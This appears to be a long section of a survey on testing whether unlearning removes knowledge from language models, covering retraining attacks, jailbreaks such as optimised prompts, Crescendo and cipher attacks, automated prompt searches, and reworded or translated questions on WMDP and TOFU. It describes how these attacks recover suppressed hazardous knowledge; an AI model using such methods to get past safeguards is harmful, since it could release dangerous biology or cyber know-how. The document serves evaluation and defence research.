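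In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured how well a model trained only on TOFU's retained authors could predict the answers about the forgotten ones. They used negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more predictable text. The model scored between about 0.5 and 2 on the forgotten authors, compared with about 8 on new questions and answers from outside the dataset. A model can therefore partly infer the forgotten answers from the style of the others. TOFU is still useful because testers can put a model that never saw the forgotten authors through the same retraining as a control. Testers who skip that control can't assume that different authors are independent, and the same concern arises when they split real facts into training and test sets.

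Reports also need to state exactly which data an attack used. Feng and colleagues cite a recovery to 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. According to *An Adversarial Perspective*, those five examples came from the forget set, and ten examples from the retain set gave 61.6%. The two results are almost equal, but the retain-set result is better evidence of stored knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, attacks that included the forgotten examples recovered far more than attacks that used indirect substitutes.

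### How the question format changes the result

WMDP's usual score compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D. A tester can also compare the probabilities of the four answer texts without listing them in the prompt, or ask the model to write an answer freely. Feng and colleagues found that the choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion.

The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions.

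| Format | Original model | After RMU | After RMU and Enhanced GCG | Share of the lost accuracy that the attack restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | 64.4% | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| Writing the answer | 59.7% | 10.6% | 26.3% | 32% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the attack looks weak when the model has to write the answer. They suggest that it may mostly improve performance on multiple-choice questions, which would overstate what the model knows. This is a fair concern about the first row, but accuracy in the second row still more than doubles in a format where blind guessing rarely works, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to test-taking.

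After retraining attacks, the unlearned models similarly tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored by answer letter, but not when scored by answer text. The shortfall was greatest for models unlearned with NPO. The format of the training data also matters. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model on multiple-choice questions and another on full documents, then retrained each in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who retrains in the other format could therefore wrongly conclude that the facts are gone.

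O'Brien and colleagues attacked models whose training data had been filtered to remove most of the relevant facts. They used 32 questions to optimise small changes to the models' activations, and the models then did surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions. The gain disappeared when they scored the text of each answer separately. They suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for choosing among options. Studies that use probes need similar controls to check that the probe did not supply the answer.

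Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format can make a model seem to know less than it does. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous biology removed. Both gained only about two points, so lack of practice didn't explain the filtered model's lower score. However, both had already seen millions of instruction-style examples, and a model without that background might gain much more.

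In their last set of tests, Feng and colleagues used the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A ratio above one suggests memorisation, because the prompt is shorter than the text. For each of 100 sampled biology questions, they searched for a short string that would make the model answer correctly. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, the search succeeded for 98% of questions on the original model, 93% after RMU and 86% after NPO. When the right letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, the rates were 90%, 42% and 47%. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it.

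Feng and colleagues' own objection applies to the letter tests. The search could use five tokens for each question, which can carry about 75 bits, while the right letter is only 2 bits. A separate search for each question can therefore easily supply the answer, so a 93% success rate is almost no evidence about stored knowledge. Compression is more informative for long answers, although a model that was never exposed to the information may also need only a short prompt to produce a predictable sentence.

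### When no never-exposed model exists

Where retraining a comparison model is too expensive, Yang and Yeung propose a substitute that needs only one unlearned model and compares the forgotten facts with similar facts that it never learned. They taught made-up facts to nine small models and produced 820 unlearned versions. For each fact they computed

$$\Delta = \text{NLL}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{base}}$$

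where NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, and "base" is the model before it learned any of the made-up facts. If $\Delta$ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the never-learned ones, the unlearned model still has some knowledge of them. They scored wordings that had not appeared in training, because many versions had lost only the trained phrasings.

In Yang and Yeung's tests, the method correctly flagged the model that still had the facts in all 45 settings, and cleared a model retrained without them in 44. But when they deliberately suppressed the facts by subtracting 10 from the scores of the correct answer's tokens, without changing the weights, the method cleared the model in 28 settings, so a clean result before any attack is not evidence that the facts were removed.

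It also failed on TOFU, where it rejected every unlearned model tested. Answers about the forgotten authors are easier to guess than answers about new ones, so even perfect unlearning would leave a difference between the two. Yang and Yeung prove more generally that never-learned facts can't serve as the standard if a model can reconstruct the forgotten facts from the retained data.

A tester can adapt the same idea to attacks by writing questions about invented facts that match the real ones in subject, length and style, and including both kinds in the test. The invented answers must not appear in anything the attacker uses. If the attack raises the score by 20 points on the forgotten facts and 12 on the invented ones, only the 8-point difference suggests stored knowledge. In multiple-choice questions, the correct options for invented facts should be as long and detailed as those for real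 facts, or the comparison will not correct for those cues.

The test needs more than a few invented facts. With four forgotten facts and four invented ones, the smallest p-value that Yang and Yeung's ranking test can give is 1 in 70, which is too large to be significant after correcting for comparisons across 20 unlearned models. With four forgotten facts and 16 invented ones, the smallest possible p-value falls to 1 in 4,845. Invented facts are easy to add, and using more of them also makes the estimate less noisy.

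### A checklist for testers

Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible ("minimal information injection") and should cover the ways people will use the model ("downstream task awareness"). They also ask testers to publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add.

For retraining, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer one way to measure it. They add up how many bits the model needs to predict each training answer just before learning from it, then subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

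$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

If encoding 100 training answers takes 150 bits in total and the final model needs 1.2 bits for each new answer, the training added about 30 bits of useful structure to the weights. A large recovery after so little learning would suggest that the knowledge was already there. But the figure is not a strict limit on what the attack taught, because one example can reveal a rule that determines many answers.

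In practice, a tester can work through these steps:

1. Measure what a never-exposed model scores before the attack, and don't assume that ignorance means 25%.
2. List everything the attack uses, including example answers, training text and any access to the original model. Count the prompts tried too, since choosing the best of 1,000 by its test score can add up to 10 bits.
3. Keep the tested answers out of the attack material, and divide questions by person or subject so that related facts stay together.
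4. Run the same attack on several never-exposed models trained with different random seeds. Report the excess gain, the final gap and how much the controls vary.
5. Run it on a model that only suppresses the facts, to check that the attack is strong enough to find them.
6. Score both multiple-choice and freely written answers, and include the format that real users would choose.
7. If no never-exposed model exists, look for one trained on filtered data or a checkpoint from before the model learned the facts. Failing that, use matched invented facts, provided the retained data doesn't give the real answers away. If none of these is possible, report that the attack worked and leave open whether the model had stored the answer.

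## Testing with jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the effect lasts only while the prompt is in the context (the text the model is currently working from). A jailbreak can therefore reveal only knowledge the model already had, unless the prompt itself contains the answer.

If developers have only trained a model to refuse, few people doubt that the knowledge is still in the weights, and a jailbreak mainly shows how much of it an attacker can use. Testers use jailbreaks on an unlearned model to find out whether any of the knowledge is left.

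### What a jailbreak costs

A jailbroken model often answers worse than it would have if it had never been trained to refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because weapon instructions are hard to grade, they made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models. They gave some models a standing instruction to avoid the subject and fine-tuned others on refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safeguards.

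They define the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{jailbroken}}}{a_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the model without any refusal training, and $a_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is the accuracy under attack on the questions that the model answered. If the first is 90% and the second 45%, the tax is 50%. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from how often the attack gets one, but it also means that the two accuracies cover different sets of questions. One attack got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, and those may have been unusually easy or hard.

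The eight jailbreaks differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. The worst cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while a simple counter-instruction did not lower Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in either subject. An attack's success in getting answers did not predict whether those answers were correct. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger models did no better, and the drop in accuracy was about as large for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

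*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found much smaller losses in newer models. The researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, most of which experienced testers had developed against real safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 put the question into a cipher. The five benchmarks consist of multiple-choice science questions that the models answer without a jailbreak, so any fall in accuracy is caused by the jailbreak prompt.

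On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason as long as possible. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then the average over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Model | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | CloningScenarios (planning laboratory work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
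| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Jailbreaks reduced recall less than reasoning. WMDP is mostly a test of recall, since prompting a model to reason before it answers adds only about one point to its score, compared with 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, because it rests on five benchmarks that differ in other ways too. It also doesn't hold for Haiku 4.5, which lost between 30% and 40% on all five.

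Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from one benchmark, CloningScenarios. Without it, the model's average loss would be about 3.5%. The unattacked scores on CloningScenarios move in steps of three points, which implies that it has only about 33 questions, so the 97.0% figure for that benchmark could easily be off by several points.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. Some of the drop may have occurred because the jailbreaks were poorly adapted to these tasks. One seems to have displaced the task instructions, and the ciphered ones worked only partly, because the model kept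 reverting to plain text.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 92% figure is the worst result for one attack in one subject, while the 7.7% figure is an average over 28 attacks and five benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues' mildest attacks reduce performance as little as any that Zhu and colleagues report.

The score a model can get by guessing also differs between tests. School mathematics problems require a numerical answer, so accuracy can fall almost to zero. On the four-option WMDP questions, guessing gives about 25%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on them before any attack, so the tax would be only 68% even if an attack reduced the model to guessing. The benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used are also all multiple-choice.

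The studies also used different attacks. In the 2025 study, the attacks that reduced accuracy most used a second model to rewrite the request, which can garble the question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the second model to leave the question unchanged, but it could still surround it with distracting context. The 2026 jailbreaks apply a fixed transformation that preserves the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, reasoning that a determined attacker would do the same.

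These differences don't explain why greater capability helped in one study and not in the other. A possible reason is that the two sets of models barely overlap in capability. On WMDP biology, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% without an attack, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study. The improvement Zhu and colleagues found therefore starts roughly where the earlier study's range stops. The comparison is loose because the prompts and question selection differed, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models.

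### Why a loss of accuracy is not a loss of knowledge

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that answers a question correctly without the prompt and wrongly with it still stores the knowledge but doesn't use it.

Zhu and colleagues' transcripts show that jailbreaks can lower accuracy by making the question harder to read. On GPQA Diamond, how well a model decoded the cipher correlated strongly with its accuracy ($r = 0.79$), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A model that misreads the question will usually get it wrong however well it knows the subject. Jailbreaks that added more text also lowered accuracy more, perhaps because the model had too much to keep track of, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

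A model can also make errors after it has understood the question. Nikolić and colleagues reworded an arithmetic problem about two workers paid in cargo so that it was about drug trafficking. The model solved a harmless version correctly. Given the trafficking version under a jailbreak, it showed its full working but misapplied some of the pay rises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

Nikolić and colleagues ruled out damage from the refusal training as the main cause of the lost accuracy. No jailbreak could have restored a damaged model's accuracy, but the counter-instruction restored it fully, and scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before they trained it to refuse mathematics and 84.6% afterwards.

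Accuracy under a jailbreak is best treated as a minimum for what the model has stored, provided the prompt doesn't reveal the answers and the tester corrects for guessing. A tester can estimate how much the prompt itself lowers accuracy by running it on the original model too. If the original model falls from 65% to 50% under the prompt, an unlearned model's score of 45% is close to the most that this prompt could reveal. Compared with 65%, the same score would look like a partial recovery.

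### Jailbreaking unlearned models

The most recent broad test, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026), applied five unlearning methods to two older open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and attacked the resulting models in three ways. Enhanced GCG, the optimised-prompt attack, needs access to the model's weights. The other two, dialogue injection and Crescendo, are scripted conversations that lead up to the question.

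The table shows some of the results on WMDP's biology questions. The original models scored 69.1% (Llama) and 65.9% (Zephyr). Among the methods in the table, OrthoGrad is designed to unlearn without disturbing what the model learned from the retain set, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would.

| Unlearned model | No attack | Optimised prompt | Dialogue injection | Crescendo |
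|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% |

Testing the OrthoGrad model with only the two conversations would have revealed no sign of the unlearned knowledge, but the optimised prompt restored 84% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

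This result doesn't show how much of the rise reflects stored knowledge, because Diamant and colleagues optimised the prompts on questions from the same set that they scored and did not test a model that had never been exposed to the knowledge. Better test-taking alone is unlikely to explain the rise, though, since 62.5% is well above the 46% scored by always picking the longest option.

The evidence against ELM is clearer. Diamant and colleagues placed ordinary school and college biology questions, with their answers, before each test question. Zephyr's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 55.8%. Examples from the hazardous test itself raised it only to 39.7%. If the examples had worked by revealing answers, the second set should have helped more. More likely, ELM suppressed the knowledge and a few harmless questions were enough to bring it back.

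Diamant and colleagues also tried an attack in which a second model writes the prompts, but dropped it because some of the prompts revealed or hinted at the answer. They could detect prompts that stated the answer outright, but found no reliable way to screen out those that only hinted at it.

### What a failed jailbreak shows

RMU held up best on the Llama model, and Diamant and colleagues describe it as robust erasure, but their Zephyr results are a reason for caution. The team tested the public RMU version of Zephyr, which *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* had raised to 53.9% in 2024. Two years later, the published code for the same prompt attack reached only 36.4%, so it missed most of the knowledge that was still in the model.

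Prompt attacks can fail for many reasons unrelated to what the model has stored. When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they found that it resisted the standard form of optimised prompt. *An Adversarial Perspective* changed the search objective, and the attack worked. Formatting can matter just as much. One of the paper's prompts gave 51.4% when the question was laid out as a chat and 31.2% when it wasn't.

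The 2024 experiments also included something close to a positive control, a version of Zephyr trained to refuse biology questions but not put through unlearning. This model presumably still had nearly all its knowledge. The optimised prompt raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 49.0%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, recovering only 58% of the accuracy lost to refusal training. The attack can therefore miss knowledge that a model still has, so its failure on another model doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

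An unlearned model may also be too damaged to answer anything. In the 2026 results, the same two scores, 24.67% and 24.74%, recur across different unlearning methods and prompts. They correspond to 314 and 315 right answers out of 1,273, as one would expect if the models gave the same letter almost every time.

Results on Diamant and colleagues' set of 100 safe biology questions support this reading. The original Llama model answered all of them correctly. When worked examples preceded the questions, four of the five unlearned versions got exactly 25 right. If a model can no longer answer safe questions under a given prompt, its failure on hazardous ones is not evidence that it has lost the hazardous knowledge. The RMU version of Llama scored only 26% on the safe questions even without the examples, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60% to 40%. Its resistance to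 jailbreaks may be a result of that damage. Testers can check for this by including safe questions from the same field in every attack.

### Automated searches for hidden knowledge

Another response to failed prompts is to try thousands more. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated this with one model that writes prompts and, for written answers, another that judges the replies. The most promising prompts go back for revision, with up to 4,220 attempts per question.

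On TOFU, a model unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, revealed 2% of the forgotten answers when asked normally and 60% under the search. A model trained to say that it didn't know went from 0% to 22%. On 100 of WMDP's biology questions, the highest score rose from 32% to 93%.

These figures are much weaker evidence about stored knowledge than they seem, because the model that writes the prompts is given the correct answer. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, but in one of the published examples it does. Hina Ameen, a fictional author in TOFU, grew up in Karachi. The unlearned model gave this answer when asked the plain question, but the judge failed to count it as a leak. The search then produced prompts that mentioned Karachi, and the judge accepted the model's reply as a leak. The model did still have the fact, but the good evidence for that is its reply to the plain question.

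Subtler hints are harder to catch. In another example, the plain question asks for an author's genre, and the answer is Star Wars. The successful prompt asks which "universe" his writing belongs to, which greatly narrows the possible answers.

The multiple-choice results are even weaker evidence. The search stops as soon as the right letter becomes the model's first choice, so it can easily supply the letter itself, as can Feng and colleagues' separate search for each question. In two of the three WMDP examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the revised question also differs in meaning from the original. A model that knows very little could therefore score 93%.

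Low scores are also inconclusive. The search raised the SimNPO model's WMDP score only from 22% to 33%. But in two printed examples on unrelated subjects, the model gave option B a probability of 85% in one and 82% in the other before the attack, and its probabilities for the other letters were also nearly the same in both. It may have strongly favoured B regardless of the question.

Rybak and colleagues argue that no prompt should be able to recover information from a model that has truly forgotten it, which is right only if whoever writes the prompt doesn't know the answer. They did not run the control, which is the same prompt search on a model trained only on TOFU's retained authors. A check that takes less work is to give the prompt writer false answers and see whether the unlearned model produces them about as often as true ones.

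### Fluent answers that are wrong

A jailbroken model may also make up an answer. The reference answer to one TOFU question is that no information is available about an author's next book. The unlearned model invented a title, and Rybak and colleagues' judge marked it as recovered knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective* found that its prompts could get the RMU model to converse normally about WMDP questions, but that the replies were often "incorrect and overconfident".

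Automated jailbreak judges often miss deliberate mistakes. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 harmful-looking replies in which models had deliberately included mistakes. Five automated judges accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks, and letting one of the judges search the web made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues didn't confirm that each reply contained mistakes, so a few of the accepted answers may have been correct.

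Their own method checks each step against web sources and tests whether the steps are in a workable order. It still accepted 42% of the replies. They also applied it to samples of answers that four earlier benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of the four, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the answers.

Some judges hardly respond to content. Wu and colleagues took 137 sets of ordinary how-to instructions and rearranged the steps so that nobody could follow them. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the instructions it had accepted before the change.

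A judge that rewards plausible prose will overstate what a model knows. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either, since the models in Wu and colleagues' collection may have known the facts they misstated. A safer way to test stored knowledge is to ask for specific facts that are hard to guess and compare the replies with a fixed answer key.

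## Testing with reworded, translated and noisy questions

Instead of using a jailbreak, a tester can ask the same question in a different form. As with a jailbreak, a correct answer shows that the model still stores the fact, but only if the prompt contains no clue to it. The hard part is changing the form of the question without changing its meaning or hinting at the answer.

### Building the variants

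Testers usually have another language model write the paraphrases. *SAUL* (2026) gives that model rules that include keeping the exact meaning and the correct answer, changing the sentence structure and copying no more than three words in a row. The model also mustn't replace a genre, profession or nationality with a related one, because that would change the question. One paraphrase per question is too few. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used three models to write several for each question, and some paraphrases drew out a correct answer that the original wording had not.

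The person or model rewording a question should not see the answer. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write roughly 53,000 paraphrases and gave it both the question and the answer. The paraphrases may therefore contain hints about the answer, a problem that Rybak and colleagues' prompt search also allowed.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) simulated typing errors by making one to five random character changes per statement, or by inserting stray punctuation at intervals ranging from 25 characters down to five. Such changes should leave names and numbers intact, since one wrong digit turns 1948 into 1949.

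*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tests the same facts with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and requests to spell out the answer letter by letter. A translation test should vary the language of the question separately from the language of the answer, because a model may understand a question in Swahili but be unable to write the answer in Swahili.

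Some published variants do more than reword the question. *Cascade* (2026) asks for each of 400 TOFU facts in five ways. One of these includes a partial clue, so it needs a control model that was never trained on the facts.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Skow and colleagues checked their translations with automatic quality scores and by translating them back into English. They excluded from training four languages whose translations scored unusually badly on at least two measures. A poor back-translation result may come from an error in the second translation, and a sentence can score as very similar to the original even though a date has changed. Someone who reads the language should therefore check a sample, especially the names and numbers.

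These tests need the same controls as jailbreaks. The tester should put every variant to the original model, to check that the question is still readable and means the same thing, and to a model never exposed to the facts, to check that the wording doesn't give the answer away. Questions about retained facts, reworded in the same way, show whether unlearning has damaged the model's ability to handle that form of question.

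### One fact in five forms

In this invented example, a model has learned that the fictional author Marta Quill was born in Tromsø, and its developers have tried to make it forget. A tester asks each version of the question about her birthplace 100 times and counts the correct answers.

| Form | Question | Original model | Never-exposed model | Unlearned model | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
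| Plain | In which city was Marta Quill born? | 96 | 2 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase | Name Marta Quill's birthplace. | 94 | 2 | 63 | 0.66 |
| Typing errors | In whcih ctiy was Marta Quill bron? | 71 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | Marta Quill was born in: (A) Bergen (B) Tromsø (C) Oslo (D) Bodø | 98 | 27 | 30 | 0.04 |
| Spanish | ¿En qué ciudad nació Marta Quill? | 40 | 1 | 35 | 0.87 |

The last column uses a formula from Skow and colleagues, who apply it to the probability of the right answer:

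$$R = \frac{u - n}{o - n}$$

Here $u$, $n$ and $o$ are the scores of the unlearned, never-exposed and original models. A value of 0 means the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the fact, and 1 means it does as well as the original.

Although the fact seems to be gone when only the plain question is asked, the paraphrase shows that it remains, because the wording contains no clue and the never-exposed model almost never answers Tromsø. Unlearning has hardly affected answers to the Spanish question, with 35 correct compared with the original model's 40. The 30 correct multiple-choice answers don't show whether the fact remains, since guessing gets 27.

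The unlearned model fails on the misspelled question even though the original model can read it, so unlearning does block that form. This failure doesn't weaken the evidence from the paraphrase, because one clear success is enough to show that the weights contain the fact.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the original model performs poorly on a given form of the question. Skow and colleagues therefore leave out a language if the original model's probability for the right answer is below 0.10 or less than 0.05 above the never-exposed model's.

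### The 2024 studies

Three studies from 2024 showed how much the form of the questions could affect whether unlearning appeared to have worked. All three used models that are now old.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich had measured "familiarity" by having GPT-4 grade how much specific knowledge of the books the model showed when continuing a text. On this measure, the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, both models' scores fell sharply, and the unlearned model still scored lower. The test provided little evidence because the original model was so weak in these languages.

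Changing the task made a much bigger difference. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions, and almost as well when it had to choose between two answers. The familiarity score rises when the model uses names and terms from the books, which the unlearning had trained it to avoid, but it can choose A or B without using them. Lynch and colleagues had no model that had never seen the books for comparison, though, so they couldn't rule out that some of the trivia was easy to guess.

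Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, deliberately used only ordinary English questions, with no typing errors or translations. In one test, they asked about two authors from the TOFU dataset at once, one forgotten and one retained. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused to answer about either. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and garbles them before they reach the model. ECO did not garble the paired question, and the model named the forgotten author. A model retrained without that author made up an answer, so the paired question itself had not revealed the name.

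They also took harmless multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2". This should not matter to anybody who knows the right answer, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did a little better with the new option. After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by about 28%. The model could still answer many of these questions without the new option, so it had the knowledge but failed to use it when the alarming term appeared.

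Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that simple prompting raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, with about 40 prompt variants, including poems, filler text, translations into 11 languages and worked examples from other subjects. The largest increase came from translating WMDP's cybersecurity questions into Farsi, which raised an unlearned Llama-3-8B model's accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%. This was still below the 25% expected from guessing and the original model's 46.6%.

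The starting score was so low because the model hardly ever answered. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions a model answered. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions it answered, shown in the last column below.

| Model and test | Most effective rewording | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 51.4% → 46.8% | 2% → 38% |
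| Llama, LLMU, biology | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 5% → 77% |
| Llama, RMU, cybersecurity | Simpler vocabulary | 6.0% → 16.4% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 18% → 60% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 37% → 91% |

The translation into Farsi made the model answer far more often, but did not make its answers more accurate. The better evidence of stored knowledge is that when the model did answer, it got 46.8% right, well above chance, though it may have answered the easier questions. For RMU, the same figure was close to chance, so its gains of 101% and 173% could be mostly from guessing on questions it had previously left unanswered. Doshi and Stickland report no scores for the original models on the reworded questions, so it is unclear how much the translations themselves lowered accuracy.

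### What later tests found

Later studies confirmed that unlearning often fails when a question takes a new form, though some methods are more resistant than others. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that Hindi filler text recovered knowledge from a model unlearned with ELM. RMU and TAR, a method designed to withstand retraining, were more resistant, but RMU produced badly formatted answers and TAR weakened general abilities.

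Ye and colleagues tested facts about 200 famous people. The table shows how much two methods lowered the probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to the right answer. Refusal tuning trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

| Form | Refusal tuning, forgotten people | Refusal tuning, retained people | Gradient ascent, forgotten people | Gradient ascent, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
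| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Letter by letter | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

The refusal-tuning results are much easier to interpret when the model is also tested on the people it was meant to remember. It had mainly learned to refuse questions that resembled its training examples, whoever they were about, and multiple-choice questions rarely triggered the refusals. The comparison also helps distinguish forgetting from general damage. When NPO was applied to another model, Mistral-7B, the probability of a correct letter-by-letter answer fell by 80% for the people it was meant to forget and by 72% for the others.

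Skow and colleagues ran the broadest language test, with 174 combinations of language and script. They trained small models on invented facts in one language, applied unlearning in that language, and compared the results with models that had never seen the facts. Training had raised the probability of the right answer, and RMU removed all of that increase when the question and answer were both in the training language. It removed 91% when only the question was in another language, and 64% when both were. In the worst language for each model, an average of 75% of the increase remained.

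In one example, a model had unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was written that way, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. The model still had the fact, and unlearning had blocked the answer for one way of writing the question.

These figures come from feeding the model the correct answer piece by piece, which can overstate what it would write unaided. In a separate test, the models wrote their own answers. Those trained to forget facts in three languages still gave complete answers to 25% to 32% of questions about those facts, averaged over those three languages and three others. These percentages may include lucky guesses.

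Some weak spots exist before unlearning. Among English paraphrases, those that changed a modal verb left the right answer most accessible after unlearning, but they had also been the easiest before it. They beat other wordings in 78% of comparisons before unlearning and 68% afterwards. A tester who looked only at the later figure could mistake an easy question for a gap in the unlearning.

Passing all these tests doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. *ICCU* (2026) adds refusal rules to the model's prompt and uses a multilingual text-matching model to decide when they apply. The model kept refusing when the questions were paraphrased or translated. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers the model's activations when a question resembles the forget set, and the model scored the same on original and paraphrased questions. Both methods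 work while the model is running and leave its stored facts unchanged.

### When ordinary models fail on odd wording

Models that have not undergone unlearning also perform worse on unusual wording. Haller and colleagues tested ten such models, from four families, on four datasets of true and false statements. They used three methods to separate the true statements from the false ones. Two were probes, one linear and one more flexible, which they trained and tested on text altered in the same way. The third was to ask the model whether each statement was correct.

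They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, they used perplexity:

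$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. For one model with public training data, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases rarer in that data.

On simple statements, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as typing errors, stray punctuation and inverted word order made the text less familiar, and the other datasets showed the same trend. Translation into French and Spanish lowered the AUC even more without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the drop.

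Haller and colleagues say that the decline occurs regardless of the model, but their results for Gemma-3 4B are nearly flat on all four datasets. They also acknowledge avoiding natural paraphrases because unusual ones that reliably keep their meaning are hard to produce.

### Two explanations

Haller and colleagues think the knowledge is probably tied to the wording the model learned it in. Alternatively, the knowledge may be intact, but the model may fail to connect an oddly worded statement with it. In either case the information is still in the weights, because the same model separated the unaltered statements.

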